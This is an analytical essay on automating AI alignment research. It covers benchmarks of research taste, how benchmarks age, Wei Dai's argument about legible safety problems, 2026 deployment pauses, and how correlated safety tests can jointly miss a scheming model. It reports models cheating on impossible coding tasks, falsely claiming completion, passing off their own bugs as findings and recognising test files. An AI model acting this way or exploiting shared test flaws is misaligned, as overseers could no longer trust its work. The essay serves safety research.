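AI systems have become very good at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, with a budget of 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

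Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach the same score in less than half the chip time. This estimate is highly uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but the trend is clearer. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled more slowly, about every 15 months over the whole period.

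This result supports leaving research to later systems less strongly than it first appears to, because each task was a human-made artifact with a clear score. Each took about 30 hours to design and build, and people and AI systems had tried to break it before anyone used it. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without showing the models the score, telling them only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

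The human-made score roughly doubled the models' efficiency, about as much as three months of progress would on the recent trend. With the score, Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5, yet it lost a similar share of its efficiency without it. If artifacts were losing value as models improved, the better model should have lost a smaller share. But four tasks are too few to establish that artifacts keep their value, and neither drop was statistically significant.

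The models responded by making their own measures in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data to test on, but the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. This seems better, though it relied on datasets other people had already made.

A benchmark designer also has to know how large a difference in scores must be to mean anything. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this variation. The experts were no more original than the models, however. No expert submission contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of 540 final submissions from the models.

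*TasteVal* doesn't cover choosing a research problem, and other work suggests that models are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Two other comparisons seem to point the other way. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported a similar result when Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own work. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled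 to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can name a promising direction, which may be fairly obvious, without being able to pick a better question than an expert. *IdeaTaste* also measures similarity to later publications, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. Models may be better at designing studies when more of the question is already settled. *TasteVal*'s tasks came with data and a score, while Epoch's planning tasks left more open.

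Epoch's examples show what could go wrong if models made artifacts without supervision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark with the same flaw would mislead every agent that used it.

In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI system choosing between its own benchmark and a better human one might choose its own.

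The models are improving quickly, though. In October the best average score was 65% of what Epoch expects from an employee, and in November Fable 5.2 reached about 82%. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, most of the remaining gap could close within a few more releases.

### How benchmarks age

A human-made benchmark can lose its value even if no AI system writes a better one, because it no longer separates good methods or models from bad ones once most of them score near the top. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. The best score was about 10% in late 2025 or early 2026, and Africa put it at 37.5% in March. By September it was 98%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that reached that score, although the problem set may have changed in between. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,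 described a similar jump in the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, where in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

Epoch's own tests have also started to become outdated. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

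Designers can slow this down. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose best possible score is far above what experts achieve, and they keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. But outside researchers can't work on secret tasks, which limits how widely these artifacts can be used.

Many benchmarks are also faulty from the start. Epoch recently reviewed eight, had enough information to judge four, and rated three of those as flawed. So AI-made benchmarks may not have to be very good to match the average human-made one.

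Safety researchers can keep some artifacts useful for longer by choosing problems that better models don't solve by default. UK AISI requests datasets of realistic alignment problems, such as those that might come up when AI does research, with "flat or inverse scaling". Flat scaling means that larger models do no better than smaller ones, and inverse scaling means that they do worse. Anthropic found an example of inverse scaling in 2022, when larger models were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion back to them. It found this trend using AI-written questions, so AI can help produce these longer-lasting artifacts too.

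The institute also wants a benchmark for the quality of research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply rise with general AI progress. Such a benchmark would be especially useful for automated alignment research, because a model could become much better at code and mathematics while still giving poor research advice.

A problem has flat scaling if it stays about the same as developers make models larger without addressing it. A capable AI agent might still find a training method that fixes the problem, and it could test that method on the dataset. The dataset could therefore keep its value through several generations of models, until somebody solves the problem or an AI system produces a better dataset.

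### Signs that human artifacts no longer help

A comparison could show whether human-made artifacts still add anything. Researchers would start from a safety concern that nobody has made precise, so that the AI system couldn't adapt a published version. Human experts would write a problem statement and a benchmark for it, and an AI system would write its own versions without seeing theirs. Equal numbers of agents would then work from each version with the same compute. A third group would receive only the vague concern. The researchers would compare all three groups on a held-out test.

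If the agents with the AI-written version did at least as well, the human artifact added nothing for that problem. If the third group also did as well, nobody needed to write anything down. The result would have to hold across several problems, including fuzzy ones, before it justified stopping this work altogether. In one of Anthropic's experiments, human ideas did not help the AARs. This is a first sign that human artifacts may be unnecessary, but those ideas were suggestions for solving a problem that people had already set up.

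Existing tests could give an earlier warning. In *TasteVal*, the loss from removing the score would shrink as models improved, because they would make equally good measures themselves. In *TASTE*, models would agree with researchers' confident judgements about proposals as often as other researchers do. Epoch would find that models choose human work over their own when it is better. A further rise in *TasteVal*'s main score would be much weaker evidence, since every model in that test receives a human-made problem.

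People would still have a role in the comparison, which is to decide what the held-out test should measure. If the AI system that made the artifacts also wrote the test, its mistakes could make those artifacts look better than they were. Tests that people use to check AI-made artifacts are therefore likely to keep their value longer than routine evaluations, which AI systems already write in large numbers.

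## The argument that well-understood problems are the wrong ones to solve

If later AI systems can make better artifacts, today's artifacts are at worst wasted. Wei Dai raises a more serious objection. He thinks solving some safety problems does harm, in which case artifacts that help people solve those problems would do more harm the better they work.

His argument is about problems that are legible in his sense, so that company leaders and policymakers can see they are unsolved. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues roughly as follows:

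1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they recognise is still open.
2. They may well deploy it while a problem they don't recognise is open.
3. So solving the recognised problems brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the other problems.

Wei Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. He argued that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He also thought that making a problem legible should usually come before solving it, since researchers are unlikely to get a solution into a deployed system if the people in charge don't understand the problem.

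Wei Dai had the idea after he heard that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often called for more philosophers in the field, but the news made him feel bad. He decided that he really wanted philosophers to work on problems that leaders couldn't yet see.

### A worked timeline

Suppose researchers solve the last recognised problem in year 4, which triggers deployment, but don't solve an obscure, serious problem until year 6. For two years, people will rely on a system that has this problem.

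| What researchers do | Deployment | Obscure problem solved | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 |
| Solve the recognised problem a year sooner | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 |
| Solve the obscure problem a year sooner | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 |
| Get leaders to recognise the obscure problem before year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6 | 0 |

Faster work on the recognised problem does harm here only because nothing else is delaying deployment. If a second recognised problem will remain unsolved until year 4, or if the AI system won't be ready before then, solving the first problem early doesn't change the deployment date.

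A third problem, also obscure, might take researchers until year 8 to solve. Once leaders recognise the second problem, deployment would move to year 6, and solving the second problem faster would lengthen the exposure to the third. Wei Dai noted that direct work on a problem can switch from good to bad once somebody makes it legible, and he wanted organisations to change direction when that happens. One commenter replied that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is probably a good way to make it clearer.

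Automated alignment researchers could make the effect much larger. If they solved the recognised problem in year 1, the exposed period would grow from two years to five. Wen and colleagues hoped that automation would free people to work on vaguer problems, but those people would have to solve the obscure problem in year 3 instead of year 6 just to keep the exposed period at two years.

It is less clear how much a lost year matters. *Wei Dai's Shortform* says that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades, at least one risk other than AI takeover would probably remain unsolved. One such risk is mistreating AI systems that have morally important experiences, and avoiding it may require a good understanding of consciousness.

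This weakens part of his own argument. Suppose researchers must solve the obscure problem before deployment, and are equally likely to do so in any of the next six years. Moving deployment from the end of year 4 to the end of year 3 lowers their chance of solving it in time from 67% to 50%. If they are equally likely to solve it in any of the next 30 years, the chance falls only from 13% to 10%. So if the obscure problems need decades, solving a recognised one a year early does little harm, and nearly all of the benefit comes from persuading leaders to wait much longer.

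### What the argument implies for artifacts

While every method does badly on a benchmark for a recognised failure, the scores give leaders a reason to wait. One commenter gave the example of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If jailbreaks keep working despite new defences, the results support a more cautious policy. Once some method does well, the same benchmark gives leaders a reason to go ahead, and thousands of agents trying to raise the score could produce such a method much sooner. Wei Dai's worry applies even if the benchmark is accurate and the problem really is solved.

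People can also use a dataset of failures either to show that a problem exists or to train the problem away. Wei Dai discussed a similar split for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. He thought gathering evidence of scheming was clearly good, but solving it might do more harm than good, because scheming could one day be the problem holding up deployment. He wasn't certain enough to talk anyone else out of trying to solve it. It would be hard to publish convincing evidence of scheming without helping the people who want to fix it.

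A clear problem statement does what Wei Dai wants only if it also shows leaders what could go wrong if they deploy a system without solving the problem.

On this view, written arguments are the most valuable artifacts because they can expose a problem that nobody knows how to measure. Wei Dai gave an example from metaethics, the study of what values are. He argued that if objective moral truths exist, developers should build AI that can find and follow them rather than AI aligned with human values, but that building AI to follow such truths would be disastrous if there are none. A third theory implies that people can't be wrong about their own values. Developers who assumed this would see no need for AI to help people avoid moral mistakes, which would be disastrous if people do make them. He suspected that many alignment researchers build in one of these assumptions without noticing. They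 couldn't use any current benchmark to find out which is right, but an essay can at least make them aware that they are assuming something.

### The problems he wants leaders to recognise

Wei Dai's list of the problems he has tried to make legible has 25 entries in four groups:

- Philosophical problems, such as metaethics and decision theory.
- Flaws in particular ideas about alignment, such as "provable" safety and corrigibility (making AI systems that let people correct them).
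- Dangers from the way people and AI systems affect each other. For instance, power that AI gives people might corrupt their values, or AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it.
- Strategic problems, such as the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while taking safety seriously.

He wanted to reach AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers and the public, as well as future AI advisers. He felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all 25 problems on his list. He thought it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can recognise, so it is very risky to base decisions only on the problems they do recognise. This general point is easier to explain than the full list, but a leader who accepts it still has no way of knowing when it is safe to proceed.

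AI advisers could help only if they were good at philosophy, which Wei Dai lists as another unsolved problem. Dai described philosophical debate as a branching tree of arguments and replies that grows exponentially. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore to settle a question, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. AI systems could extend the tree very quickly, but they may judge poorly which branches to follow, and people may not have time to read all the output. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI decide.

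Partly for this reason, he wants philosophers to make these problems legible to others before trying to solve them. He also complained that alignment teams at AI companies had almost no professional philosophers to rely on, and compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

Some readers doubted that the obscure problems were important. One argued that the longer a problem goes without anyone explaining how it could lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. This reader suggested recording how much time people had spent looking for such an explanation for each problem. That record would be a useful artifact, and AI agents could probably do much of the search for explanations.

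Another critic thought many of the problems could wait until after very powerful AI arrives, when a more capable society could work on them. Wei Dai replied that part of the transition would already have happened by then. If the first such system reasons badly about questions that lack quick feedback, the society that depends on it may do so too, and that society can't go back and build a different system first. This applies to some entries more than others, since whether AI could manipulate its users matters from the first day, while some of the questions about distant universes can probably wait.

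### Whether leaders would wait

The argument fails if leaders deploy powerful AI regardless of which problems remain unsolved. Several commenters expected this. One thought competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another pointed to July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

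Wei Dai answered that the argument would still work if "likely to hold up deployment" replaced "legible". But it would then cover much less research. When someone asked for the most legible problems, he named answers that xAI considered "woke", models expressing a wish for human extinction, and models helping terrorists. A critic thought that even this list overestimated the companies' caution, because xAI had released several "woke" versions of Grok and people could jailbreak most models into helping with terrorism. The critic added that researchers could avoid all of these problems and hardly change what they worked on.

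Carlsmith's new job was an example. According to one commenter, he would be working on Anthropic's model spec, which describes how a model should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a powerful system because the spec was poor, so a better spec would make the system safer without speeding up its release.

The earlier timeline can include this uncertainty. If competition forces deployment in year 2, regardless of which problems remain unsolved, then solving the recognised problem in year 3 instead of year 4 removes a year of exposure to it and doesn't change exposure to the obscure one. If leaders wait with probability *p*, the faster work adds an average of *p* years of exposure to the obscure problem and removes an average of 1 − *p* years of exposure to the recognised one. If a year of exposure is equally bad for both, the faster work does net harm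 only if *p* is above 50%. If the obscure problem is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

The disagreement about scheming shows why *p* is so important. Wei Dai's critic thought that a pause to wait for a solution to scheming was not very likely. The critic also thought that replacing widely used scheming models with honest ones would be much more valuable than replacing honest models with a temporary pause. Anyone who accepts both judgements should work on scheming, and build datasets and benchmarks for it, even if other problems remain obscure.

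Work on recognised problems can also teach researchers what they need to solve less recognised ones. According to Wei Dai, Paul Christiano gave a version of this reply, arguing that aligning current models might be a necessary step towards aligning much more capable ones. Wei Dai asked whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter argued that safety research is most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in real systems and test solutions. The problems will probably be legible by then, so researchers who avoid legible problems would stop working on them just as progress becomes easier.

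One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly to it. Wei Dai replied that the same defence would excuse work on making AI more capable, which also does harm only if somebody deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that leaders will wait. He also accepted that markets are a real obstacle, and thought people have to override them, for instance through international agreements, regulation or bans.

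### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 supported Wei Dai's premise more than his critics might have expected. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety policy did not require this decision. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, for defensive work.

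In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic said its safeguards against misuse had become strong enough. Separate AI systems now checked requests and passed those about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

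Anthropic recognised a problem, held back a model, worked on the problem and then released a similar model, which is close to the pattern Wei Dai described. However, it didn't wait for a complete solution. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. Leaders may therefore wait only until a problem looks manageable, which can happen long before it is solved.

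Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). CIO Dive traced the order to a warning from Amazon that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models had the same vulnerability, but it also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported.

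According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Secretary cleared Mythos 5 for some trusted partners two weeks after the order, citing Anthropic's progress on the risks. Fable 5 returned soon afterwards. Government researchers had tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block harmless requests more often.

Amazon's warning led people with authority to stop a deployment, which is what Wei Dai hopes a good written argument will do. The classifier helped get the model back into use, the kind of effect he fears. But the warning was about cyberattacks, which officials already took seriously. A paper on metaethics would be much less likely to get the same response.

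OpenAI also held back models because of problems it recognised. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The evaluations helped reveal a new kind of failure but also helped return the model to use, and it would be difficult to keep the first effect and avoid the second.

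In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Constellation Research's news report *OpenAI* lists the new safeguards, including stronger isolation for untrusted code and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

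These delays all lasted weeks or months, so they don't show that a company would wait years while competitors caught up. They also concerned misuse or misbehaviour already demonstrated in an existing model. In April, Anthropic warned of a less immediate problem: without further progress, its alignment methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. The problem was clear enough for the company to publish, but it wasn't among the main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Fable 5 two months later.

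Benchmarks and datasets for that problem are therefore less likely to speed up deployment than a better defence against jailbreaks. This could change if companies or governments start requiring evidence that alignment methods will work on the next generation of models. Better benchmarks would then make the requirement easier to meet, and Wei Dai's objection would apply to them more strongly.

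## The argument that measurable targets will give false confidence

Wei Dai's objection applies even if researchers solve the problem they are measuring. Bowkis and colleagues instead worry that the evidence will convince researchers they have solved it when they haven't. Ordinary mistakes that nobody caught would be enough to cause this, even if AI agents didn't sabotage the research.

### The overall safety assessment

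The argument assumes a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Agent 0 researches how to align Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. Every step ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or somebody's judgement.

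Developers hope this assessment will show a low risk, but it must also be calibrated, meaning that among 100 agents with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one should be scheming. If the next agent will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research. One overconfident assessment can therefore undermine all the later ones.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with two hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks in the assessment: judging what test results show about an AI system's real alignment, and combining many results that could all be wrong for the same reason. They set aside the possibility that Agent 0 is already scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since developers would then at least know they had failed.

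### From test results to real alignment

Developers can't safely let a powerful AI system misbehave just to see whether it would, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. Someone must then judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the system's behavior in real use.

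Measurable targets can give false confidence even when the test results are accurate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming. Barrett and colleagues had found that the test tasks only weakly supported the argument's main claims, which were that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

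*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating an upper limit on the confidence a clean benchmark result can justify, and publishing that limit with the result. This would be a useful addition to any safety benchmark. But the method doesn't yet cover other evidence, such as interpretability findings, or include a way to combine the limits for different kinds of evidence.

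The problem could get worse if agents also invent the measures they try to score well on. In Anthropic's first experiment, automated alignment researchers tried to raise a score that people had invented, called performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect measures that agents invent to contain more flaws that are hard to spot, and every later project that used such a measure would inherit its flaws.

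### Five tests with one flaw

Suppose developers have five tests, and each misses a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032, or about one time in 3,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one flaw blinds all five tests. For instance, the model may be able to recognise the software that all five use. The chance that every test misses the model is then

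0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0503,

or about 5%, which is more than 150 times higher.

The flaw would be hard to notice by checking the tests one at a time, because it raises each test's miss rate only from 20% to 24%. It causes about a fifth of each test's misses, but more than 99% of the cases in which all five tests miss.

The difference also affects the overall safety assessment. Suppose developers initially see a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, and the tests never flag an aligned model. After five clean results, they should put the chance of misalignment at about 1 in 28,000 if the tests are independent, but at about 1 in 180 given the possible shared flaw.

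Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned model passes them all |
|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 0.032% |
| Five tests with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5.03% |
| Ten tests with a 5% chance of the same shared flaw | 5.00% |
| The five flawed tests, plus an independent one that misses 20% of the time | 1.01% |
| The five flawed tests, plus an independent one that misses 50% of the time | 2.52% |

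An independent test that catches a misaligned model only half the time adds far more than five good tests that share the old flaw. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to reach a similar conclusion about AI auditors. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, and shared causes make all similar auditors miss the same 1% or more, then adding one independent auditor is better than adding any number of similar ones. In practice, even auditors with nothing in common may miss the same faults because some faults are hard to find.

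Bowkis and colleagues describe ten hypothetical papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions could be wrong, even though each paper is correct given its assumptions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) relates this kind of problem to a 2004 result by Dietrich and List about juries. If all jurors rely on the same body of evidence, it can mislead them however competent they are, and adding jurors doesn't fix that.

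Some of these connections are hard to find because a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to interfere with its own training, the results of every paper that assumed it couldn't may become invalid at the same time. Developers could use only a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them.

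People who write safety cases face the same difficulty, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from them, such as diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods are also incomplete. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) presents a method for calculating confidence that assumes independence, and notes that this assumption is often false, for instance when several measures use the same dataset.

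### How much AI judges have in common

Researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority answer served as the correct one. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

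*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

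People share biases too, but in forecasting, AI systems seem to share them more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

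One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old, but better models may share even more errors. Both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable or accurate models make more similar mistakes. Asking another company's model to review the work may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

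On one benchmark, six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five weaker, openly available models raised this to 3.83. Developers who want a second opinion on alignment research might gain more from a weaker but different model than from another leading model. But all of these studies used tasks with reference answers, and nobody knows how correlated models' errors are when they judge something like a safety case.

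### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

Human research also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-made research will be harder to find:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that somebody is testing it.
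3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their work has more errors in common than work by different people.
4. Agents can produce far more research. A larger body of evidence has more hidden connections, and reviewers have less time for each result.
5. Aligning a superintelligent system may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

A large volume of automated research could help catch mistakes, because agents can easily repeat each other's experiments. But agents running the same model will probably share its blind spots. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more often when they already find that answer plausible. An AI reviewer may therefore be worst at catching the mistakes it would have made itself.

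Current models make many errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their argument is mostly a prediction about later agents, which will work on tasks that are harder to check.

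### Why trial and error may come too late

Scientists have often been wrong for decades and still made progress. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned this idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Nobody had to judge every paper correctly the first time, because later experiments exposed the mistake.

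In alignment, deploying a misaligned system may be the experiment that exposes the mistake. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, and eventually let it run a business. Mistakes become more expensive at each stage, but the company can usually learn from them and continue. After deploying a misaligned superintelligence, people might not be able to try again.

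This part of the argument is weaker if problems appear gradually. A commenter on Griffin's note thought AI progress had been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, and found this reassuring. OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks fits this view, since the company caught the misbehaviour during limited internal use. Each such small failure could also reveal that several tests share a flaw.

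Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, doesn't expect this to continue. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a shift will come when AI systems become too capable for people to supervise reliably. All of today's data come from before that point. He compared the situation to training a program to play Go against an opponent of fixed strength. The program first improves, then learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and finally loses badly to anyone stronger.

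### Which artifacts this makes more valuable

The argument weakens the case for building many benchmarks. According to Wehner's figures, better feedback would speed up safety research more than any other improvement, but ten tests with the same flaw provide little more evidence than five. Designers of a new benchmark should first ask what could make the existing ones all fail at once, then try to build one that would still work.

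Benchmarks and datasets would also be more useful with a record of what they depend on, such as the model that wrote the questions, the model that scored the answers, the software, and the main assumptions about how a misaligned system would behave. Anyone who later combined the results could see some of the dependencies they share. The record would take little work to make, though it wouldn't reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed.

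Materials for practising and checking fuzzy judgements become more valuable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several:

- Logs from completed research projects, including notes from meetings, so that researchers can test whether an agent continues a project as well as people did.
- Datasets of correlated events, to test whether agents can estimate how likely several things are to go wrong together.
- Tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, so that researchers can find out which methods help the non-experts.
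- Collections of research papers in which one team has hidden errors for another team to find with AI help.

All of these are research artifacts, so the argument supports making some artifacts and casts doubt on others. Completed projects won't stay useful as tests for long, because a project is a fair test only if its results came out after the agent's training data ends. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of new ones. Records of how people judged research and arguments could serve a similar purpose.

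Another proposal is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to check. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the papers' score would depend on how accurate the predictions were. This would reduce the amount people have to read, but if the original research rests on a false assumption, the condensed papers could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

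### Can automated experiments improve human judgement?

Joe Carlsmith offers the most detailed reply. He accepts that writing a safety case is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to fit different kinds of evidence together. But he thinks automated experiments can improve how people evaluate such work.

For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then use the system to try to reproduce those results, using various methods to check its work. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find the ones they had missed. They could build a simulated civilisation, ask for forecasts about it and run the simulation forward to check the forecasts. Automated researchers could also invent new experiments of this kind.

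This plan seems good, and Bowkis and colleagues propose very similar experiments, but it doesn't fully answer their argument. Somebody still has to decide whether a method that works for string theory and planted mistakes will also work for an overall safety assessment, which again means judging what a proxy shows. The experiments might also share a flaw if the same agents design them all. Carlsmith's plan is more convincing for his immediate goal of getting AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts. The harder problem of superintelligence would remain, but these systems would provide much more labour for working on it.

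Another reply is that alignment is less unusual than it seems. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on a discussion forum, points out that nobody can wait for a clinical trial each time they update a model that designs drugs. Even capabilities researchers have to choose which score to raise, and they sometimes choose badly, as when ChatGPT became too flattering. AI companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to build agents that judge research well, and their methods may work for safety research too. According to the essay, though, the companies may not succeed before someone builds superintelligence.

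Carlsmith finds some comfort in this as well, but notes that mistakes in other fields may do less harm. Companies might also automate capabilities research first and turn to fields like biology only when AI is already dangerous.

More importantly for this argument, the essay also concedes that one step is harder in AI safety than in other fields: judging whether a line of research will really make superintelligence safe. Commercial pressure will probably improve most of the work that leads up to an overall safety assessment, but it is least likely to help with the assessment itself.

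### Training agents on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably, and that training them on human approval won't be enough. One of the two remedies they discuss is generalisation, which means training an agent on tasks that people can check and hoping the skill carries over to tasks they can't.

For instance, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also learns to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over, because they don't know how to grade the harder task.

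Carlsmith suggests approaching this in steps. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that the model will succeed on level 3, provided it isn't deliberately misleading them and nothing important changes between the levels.

Irving is more distrustful. He recalled that, around 2022, a DeepMind model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. He thinks stronger models may generalise better, but not enough to rely on.

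He does expect AI systems to become good at many fuzzy tasks within a few years, because companies keep collecting data on tasks that are harder to verify. More of this data would help with tasks that people can judge well, such as writing, but where human judgement is systematically wrong, it would teach agents to repeat the mistake.

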